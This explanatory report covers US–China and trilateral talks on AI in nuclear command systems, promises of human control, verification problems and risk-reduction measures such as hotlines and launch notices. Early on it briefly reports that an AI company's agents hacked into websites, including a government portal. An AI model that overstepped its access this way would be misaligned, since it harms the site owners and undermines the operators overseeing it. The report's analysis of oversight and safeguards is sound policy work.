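In mid-September 2026, American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they warned that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The experts' dialogue helps inform official talks.

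About a week later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology. The two governments announced the same channel and dialogue but used different names for the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, still refers to AI.

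Recent accidents had made the danger easier to imagine. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions that the American company OpenAI acknowledged its AI agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He came close to acknowledging a shared danger, although he was not speaking specifically about nuclear weapons.

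The talks had causes other than fear. Relations had been improving since before the two presidents met in Beijing in May. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of that summit, credited the meeting with starting to build institutions for mutual vulnerabilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. A leader who feels ahead may find it easier to admit a danger, as Kennedy and Reagan perhaps did.

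The public descriptions of the channel do not mention nuclear command. They also leave open what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end, questions the investor Stephen Wu raised in the same article. If a Chinese missile-warning model failed because someone had tampered with its training data, officials might not know whether to use this channel, a military one or neither.

Trump and Xi discussed the subject again on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In the Chinese account that Rediff quotes, which is vaguer, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 agreement on nuclear use, but for now it is one official's description of a private conversation.

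### The Shenzhen declaration

Later on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) gives their declaration, which has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev sentence and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but gave no date. The declaration does not mention AI, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

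On 11 November the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three governments had spent weeks discussing a possible agenda that included AI in nuclear command. *США, Китай і Росія готують переговори про ШІ та ядерну зброю*, a Ukrainian summary from Головне в Україні, adds that one source thought a commitment on AI would be easy to reach because it would largely match positions the governments had already taken. But Russia was more cautious and had not publicly supported the American and Chinese position on human control. AI might be missing from the declaration because Russia objected, because time ran short, or because the source was too optimistic. Several other outlets carried the story, but all relied on the South China Morning Post's report.

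China and the United States also wanted different kinds of talks. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that China opposed putting nuclear disarmament on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Vedomosti's *Россия, США и Китай ведут переговоры по повестке насчет ИИ* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that China wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while the Americans wanted a freer conversation. Leaders who only read prepared statements have little chance to learn what the others fear.

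Xi came closest to describing how an unwanted war might start. He warned that mistrust could turn minor friction into major conflict and called for ways to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that Trump said the three countries could reduce the risk of nuclear weapons being used. As reported, neither remark mentions a false alarm, an accident or a specific weakness in the speaker's own forces, so the other leaders would have learned little from either.

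Prestige may explain the declaration better than fear. Wang Dan, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the nuclear discussions mainly a "big topic to show leadership" in CNA's *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy*. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. An opinion article, Mail & Guardian's *The Shenzhen Summit Was Not a Photo Op* (2026), is more favorable, comparing the summit with February, when New START had just expired and the three governments had no joint channel. China's agreement to discuss nuclear risks in this group is new, and its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that working-level coordination would continue.

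The wording has a drawback for the four states outside the treaty's group of five. The three powers promised in a single sentence to reduce nuclear risks and prevent proliferation, so Indian and Pakistani officials could suspect that any invitation to join would come with criticism over the NPT. North Korea might see more of an opening, because the South China Morning Post's sources said that its denuclearisation had largely dropped off the planned agenda. China reportedly thought that Washington and Pyongyang should handle that issue themselves.

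A dialogue without a timetable is also easy to abandon. American and Chinese officials discussed arms control in November 2023, but ECFR says China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Xi again told Trump that the United States had to "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

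## From a promise of human control to measures that can be checked

Governments have made different promises about human control of nuclear weapons. The American promise covers the information that reaches the president, while the statement China accepted covers only the decision to use the weapons. Neither specifies what a person must do at each step, and no foreign government could inspect the software to find out. Some narrower measures, such as giving notice of a missile test, leave evidence that the other side can see.

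### What each government promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The same year, the United States, the United Kingdom and France gave the NPT review conference a joint paper with similar wording. Su and colleagues quote its reference to actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The word "informing" extends the American promise to warning data and advice, but each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

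Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the American sentence was put in a paragraph on unintended escalation in the 2022 review, and that Washington then spent about two years getting a similar statement from Beijing. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a larger aim in June 2023. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, he wanted a global accord that AI could never authorise nuclear use without a human in the decision loop.

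Washington got a one-sentence statement from one country, China, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote this White House wording in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Vaddi calls the sentence much simpler and less expansive than the American text. He would not call it an agreement, but he counts it as a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

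His former colleague Chris McGuire complains that people misremember these statements as a ban on AI in NC3, when they concern the launch decision. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani drew the same distinction in an October 2025 paper for RSIS and thought it unrealistic to expect the two countries to limit AI in NC3. The November 2026 meetings have not clearly proved them wrong. Bessent described a broad understanding about military decisions, but The Korea Times reports that Trump said only that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good.

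China's white paper of November 2025 returned to the phrase human control over "relevant weapons systems". The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes the document as China's most definitive statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, so its wording matters. The phrase is broader than the 2024 sentence because it can cover conventional weapons. But it may also require less, since China decides which systems are relevant and a rule about weapons might not apply to warning software.

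Russia has promised nothing comparable. Su and colleagues quote the commander of its missile forces, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His reason was that nobody had fully studied the technology, so his view could change as it improves.

### American law and the Pentagon in 2026

American law adds little to the 2022 promise. In the defence act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, but it did not list the warning or advisory tasks that need a person. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. That ban would have been easier to enforce than a principle, because auditors can trace spending, but it would not have covered software that advises the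 president.

For conventional weapons, a Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Su and colleagues consider a lower standard than the one for nuclear weapons. Most American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces, so it is unclear which standard applies to software that processes data from a satellite that detects both kinds of missile.

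The Pentagon has meanwhile become keener on AI. In January 2026 it adopted a strategy that calls for an "AI-first" department. Two months later the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). A year earlier, his predecessor had spoken of moving towards adopting AI. The newer statement does not show that AI is part of the launch process, since the command's mission also includes planning and intelligence work. But interpreting data is part of "informing" a president, and the Pentagon has not said publicly which of these uses it counts as critical.

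### What a person has to do at each step

The promises don't specify how much a person does before and after the president's decision. At each step, designers could require a person to act, allow a person to veto the software's actions, or have a person only watch.

| Step | A person must act | A person may veto | A person only watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An officer passes the alert on | The alert goes up unless an officer cancels it within 60 seconds | The alert goes straight to the president's advisers |
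| Ranking options | An adviser reads every option and sets the order | Software sets the order and an adviser can change it | The president sees the software's list |
| Targeting | An officer approves each new target | New targets load unless an officer objects | Targets update while officers monitor them |
| Transmission | An officer sends the coded order | Software sends the order unless an officer stops it | Software sends the order once the president's code checks out |

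Three choices at each of four steps make 81 possible systems. The president makes the decision in every one, so all 81 would satisfy the promise of November 2024, including the one in which everyone else only watches.

The American wording of 2022 is stricter, but how much stricter depends on which steps count as "critical". If all four steps are critical and "in the loop" means that a person must act, only one of the 81 systems complies. If a government decides that only transmission is critical, 27 comply. Governments also disagree about what "in the loop" means. Su and colleagues note that some may equate human control with a person on the loop, who can intervene but need not approve anything.

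Negotiators could borrow from the long debate on autonomous conventional weapons. A 2024 UN report that Su and colleagues summarise lists abilities that a human operator needs, including exercising judgement, limiting targets, changing the mission and switching the system off. These are more useful than the word "control" because an examiner can test them, for example by checking in an exercise whether an officer can stop the software from loading a target.

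A person whose approval is required may still have little influence over the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, questions what human control means if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments or have too little time to do otherwise. A rule that an officer must approve each alert therefore needs a second rule about what the officer sees first, such as the original readings from each sensor.

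### Whether the promises give false comfort

Su and colleagues cite some experts who say that, without benchmarks, promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A legislator who hears that a human is in the loop may not ask whether that human has ten minutes or ten seconds to decide. A government can also repeat the promise to deflect questions about its warning software, which the promise may not cover.

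Officials from countries without nuclear weapons have privately raised a different objection. They fear that insisting on human control makes it sound acceptable for a human to order a nuclear strike. Su and colleagues report that such doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear use from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

Participants in a discussion reported in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) were more positive, arguing that nonbinding agreements can still reduce risk and build trust. The 2024 sentence has done some of this by giving later negotiators agreed wording to start from.

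A government's promise is more useful if someone could show that the government had broken it, even though such promises give less comfort when announced. "Humans will remain in control" is nearly impossible to break, because some human is always involved somewhere. A government could easily break the promise that "no alert will change the readiness of missile crews until an officer has read data from two separate sensors," and an officer who saw a violation could report it.

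### Why software is harder to verify than a launcher

Arms inspectors usually check things they can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring their neutron emissions.

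Inspectors can also learn a lot from a sample. Suppose a state has 50 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on five of them. Inspectors who choose ten at random have a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. This works because the state can't remove the warheads from a missile while the inspectors are on their way to it.

Software offers no such evidence. An engineer can replace a program in minutes, and a satellite cannot photograph a hidden copy. Inspectors could record a file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it on a later visit. A match would show that the file was the same, but not that it was safe or that the command centre's computers were running it.

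Reading the program would not settle the matter either. Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for interpreting trained models are still too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Ankit Panda, in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency can define a significant quantity of plutonium or enriched uranium, but nobody can name an amount of computing power that makes an AI system dangerous.

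Behaviour is easier to check than code. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, and a crew could see when another ship broke them by coming too close. Su and colleagues suggest similar rules for military systems that use AI. They also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban would have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. Inspectors might recognise an uncrewed torpedo, but they would struggle to establish how much its software decides.

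### Seven measures compared

The seven measures in the table differ most in how well other governments could check them.

| Measure | What it could prevent | What it reveals | How others could check | Could the four join without a ruling on status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | Hidden faults and unapproved uses of AI | Nothing, unless the state publishes something | They could see only that a review took place | Yes, each alone |
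| Separate sensors and models | One error that looks like two confirmations | Little as a general rule, but weak points if detailed | Hardly at all | Yes, if they have two kinds of sensor |
| Pledge not to attack NC3 by cyber means | Sabotage, and spying that looks like sabotage | Which systems matter, if there is a list | Only by finding and tracing an intrusion | India and Pakistan could; Israel would need general wording; North Korea is unlikely |
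| Incident notification | An accident that looks like an attack | That something went wrong | By comparing notices with their own radar records | Yes, in pairs |
| Crisis hotline | Silence or delay in a crisis | Almost nothing | Through regular test calls | Yes, in pairs |
| Missile pre-launch notice | A test that looks like an attack | The time and area of the test | With radars and satellites | Yes; India and Pakistan already exchange notices |
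| Shared testing standards | Software that fails on known false alarms | Test methods, but not necessarily results | By watching demonstrations, though not on real systems | Yes, through technical experts |

### Reviews and separate sensors

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, describes a fail-safe review as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check for ways in which nuclear weapons might be used by accident, inadvertently or without authorisation. The United States carried one out after 2022. Isabelle Williams argues in the organisation's article that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems mostly behave as their designers intended.

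A review would have to start by finding where AI is used. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight areas to search, from weapons research and maintenance to planning and force direction. It also recommends firebreaks, rules that stop a tool from being used for a more sensitive job without new tests and approval. For example, a program might predict which missiles are likely to break down. If planners began using its predictions to decide which missiles to fire first, a maintenance tool would have become part of nuclear planning without anyone deciding that it should.

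Israel could hold such a review without telling anyone, which would be convenient for Israel but would not reassure its neighbours. A government that wanted credit for a review could publish the questions it asked, the date the review ended and whether the reviewers were independent, while keeping the answers secret.

Keeping sensors and models separate protects against the shared errors in the earlier Bayes example. A government could adopt the rule that two alerts do not confirm each other if the same model processed both. A state with only one kind of warning sensor would need more than software changes to meet this rule. It would have to buy another kind of sensor or agree that an alert from the one it has is never enough reason to prepare a launch.

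### A pledge not to attack command networks

A pledge against cyberattacks could name the systems it protects or describe what they do. India and Pakistan already exchange the coordinates of their nuclear facilities, but a list of nuclear communication centres would be far more useful to an attacker. It would be better to describe the systems, for example as "any system that warns of nuclear attack or carries nuclear orders", and leave each side to judge what that includes. Under this wording, though, an intruder might enter a shared military network without knowing that it carried nuclear orders.

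Nobody can prove that a network is free of spies, but a pledge might still restrain a government that expected to be caught eventually. If the victim has a 10 per cent chance of finding and correctly tracing each intrusion, and the chances are independent, a government that makes ten intrusions has a 65 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. That risk is some deterrent to routine spying, but a weak one to a government that plans a single attack at the start of a war.

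An attack by a third party could also look like a broken pledge, so China and the United States would need a way to ask each other about an intrusion before they reacted. Su and colleagues report that Chinese and American experts have discussed the risk of such a mistake.

The United States would probably refuse to extend the pledge to North Korea, because U.S. "left of launch" operations are meant to stop missiles before they fly. North Korea has just as little reason to believe such a promise.

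### Notices and hotlines

A sensible rule would require governments to report events that the other side could see and misread, such as a missile launched by mistake or bombers that took off after a false alarm. It would not require them to report every software fault, which they are unlikely to do anyway. This limits what a state has to admit, and it makes the rule easier to check because the other side can compare the notices it received with its own sensor records.

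A hotline is useful even before either side understands what has happened. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI and suggest that India and Pakistan might benefit from one. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a similar line for cyber incidents. Because voices can be forged, any new line would be safer if it used written messages with codes agreed in advance instead of telephone calls. Duty officers could send a test message every day to show that the line was staffed.

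Notices of missile tests are the easiest of the seven measures to verify, because a launch is hard to hide from a state with the right sensors. India belongs to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement for announcing launches, but Pakistan, China and North Korea do not. Even North Korea has told Japan about planned satellite launches, and Japan did not have to recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state to receive the notices.

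A government can receive a launch notice and still fail to pass it to its radar operators. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Modern warning software could receive such notices directly and mark a launch as expected. It should also check that the number of missiles and their direction match the notice, because an attacker could announce one test and fire twenty missiles.

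### Shared tests

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. A general certificate of quality would therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles missile warnings. The participants wanted separate tests for each use.

States could share the tests without sharing the results. For example, engineers from several countries could build a public collection of past false alarms, from the 1960 moonrise to the Norwegian rocket. Each government would test its own software on them in secret. Developers would soon train their models on these cases, so the collection would need new ones. Even then, a good score would prove only that the software could avoid old mistakes.

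Su and colleagues also suggest adapting the shutdown mechanism that major technology companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. A model that writes summaries would be simple enough to switch off, but switching off missile-warning software in a crisis could leave officers blind unless they had practised working without it.

### A package for India and Pakistan

Khan proposes that India and Pakistan reaffirm human control over nuclear launches, set up a drone hotline, make automated air defences pause before attacking new targets, and informally agree not to use cyber operations against systems close to nuclear command. She argues that these steps require only that both countries recognise they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other deeply. She does not draft a text, so the wording and times that follow are illustrative.

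The two governments could begin by publishing separate national statements on the same day, so that neither had to sign a document with the other. Each might read: "Only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons, and only a person may send the order. Two alerts will not count as confirmation if the same software produced both." The promise about who decides should be easier to make than those about sending the order and confirming an alert, since Khan notes that neither government has signalled support for letting machines make nuclear decisions.

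A further sentence would protect India's and Pakistan's legal positions: "Nothing in this statement, or in any message sent under it, affects either government's position on the NPT, on nuclear status or on Jammu and Kashmir." The sentence must mention Kashmir because the two countries disagree about where the border lies. If Pakistan reported a drone "over Indian territory", the message could support India's claim. Messages should therefore give coordinates and no place names.

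The notification procedure would apply to any drone or missile that crossed, or appeared to cross, the line between their forces. Within five minutes, duty officers would send a coded written message asking whether the objects belonged to the other side. It would give their number, position and direction, and the time. Within an hour, both sides would send what Khan calls rapid clarification, explaining which systems had fired, which signals were false and what the software had misidentified. Sending a message would not count as admitting fault.

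Suppose two Indian surveillance drones lose contact with their operators on a tense night and drift towards a Pakistani missile base while someone transmits false radar signals. Pakistan's air-defence software combines the real and false signals, and a language model summarises them as a coordinated attack by 40 drones on strategic forces. The drones are 50 kilometres away and fly at 150 kilometres an hour, so they would arrive in 20 minutes.

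| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The software reports 40 drones. The air defences track them but may not add them as targets until an officer confirms them. |
| 02:12 | The officer looks at a second radar whose data did not pass through the software. It shows two slow objects. |
| 02:14 | Pakistan sends India the number, positions and direction of the reported drones. |
| 02:18 | India replies that it has lost two surveillance drones, gives their last positions and says it has launched nothing else. |
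| 02:20 | The positions match the second radar. The commander orders the air defences to shoot down the two drones and leaves the missile launchers in their shelters. |
| 03:10 | Both sides send their fuller explanations. |

Without the pause, the air defences might have fired dozens of missiles at nothing. Indian radars would have detected those missiles, and Pakistan might have moved its nuclear launchers out of their shelters to protect them.

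India's denial is the weakest evidence in this exchange, because a government that was attacking would also deny it. The second radar matters more. India's reply helps mainly by explaining the two objects the second radar detected, which gives the commander a reason to wait. If that radar had shown 40 objects, Pakistan would have been right to ignore the denial.

The procedure would help little against a ballistic missile, because India's answer arrived eight minutes after the alert and a missile could fly from Lahore to Delhi in about five. The package is better suited to the drones that now cross the border regularly, and to keeping a conventional incident from reaching the nuclear forces. It could also fail if armed groups launched the drones, because Pakistan might not know who had sent them and India might not believe its answer that they were "not ours".

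India could check Pakistan's messages against its own radar records, but not whether Pakistan's air defences paused or whether its alerts came from separate software. If Indian radars recorded 60 Pakistani drones crossing in a year and Pakistan reported 45 of them within five minutes, both governments would know that the procedure worked three times in four. They could discuss the other 15 before relying on the procedure for anything more dangerous.

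### Bilateral, nine-state and unofficial talks

Two governments can fit a procedure to their own geography, as in the drone example, and they can also discuss particular weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the United States or China could share its analysis of a specific AI system and how it might lead to escalation, then let the other side correct its assumptions. This could reveal a misunderstanding that a general promise would not reveal. It would also disclose what the country's intelligence agencies had learned, so officials would probably begin with systems that were already public.

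The United States has also approached larger groups, giving Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear-weapon states proposals on transparency and risk reduction in early 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Before the Shenzhen summit, Daryl Kimball told the Russian state news agency TASS that Trump, Xi and Putin might agree to a binding declaration on human control and start technical talks on reducing the risks of military AI. They did neither. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) suggests that they agreed on little.

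A simple rule would suit all nine nuclear-armed states better than a detailed procedure. Each government could publish the same sentence on sending launch orders without meeting the others or signing a joint document. Israel could apply the sentence to all its weapons and so avoid mentioning nuclear ones. Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council might endorse such declarations, but this could undermine the arrangement. The council's five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and India would be unlikely to welcome their approval of its nuclear policy. Su and colleagues also propose a UN study that would ask every government for its views, which would avoid this problem.

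Unofficial talks bring together academics and retired officers, sometimes with serving officials attending in a private capacity. The Federation of American Scientists recommends them partly because AI developers and nuclear officials do not understand each other's work well enough to write precise rules. Such a group could define "critical", build the collection of false alarms or rehearse the drone procedure, and no government would have to accept the result. Pakistani and Indian participants could then take a tested text home. The text would still need the support of the officers who control the radars and missiles, so the talks would be more useful if some participants had recently retired from that work.
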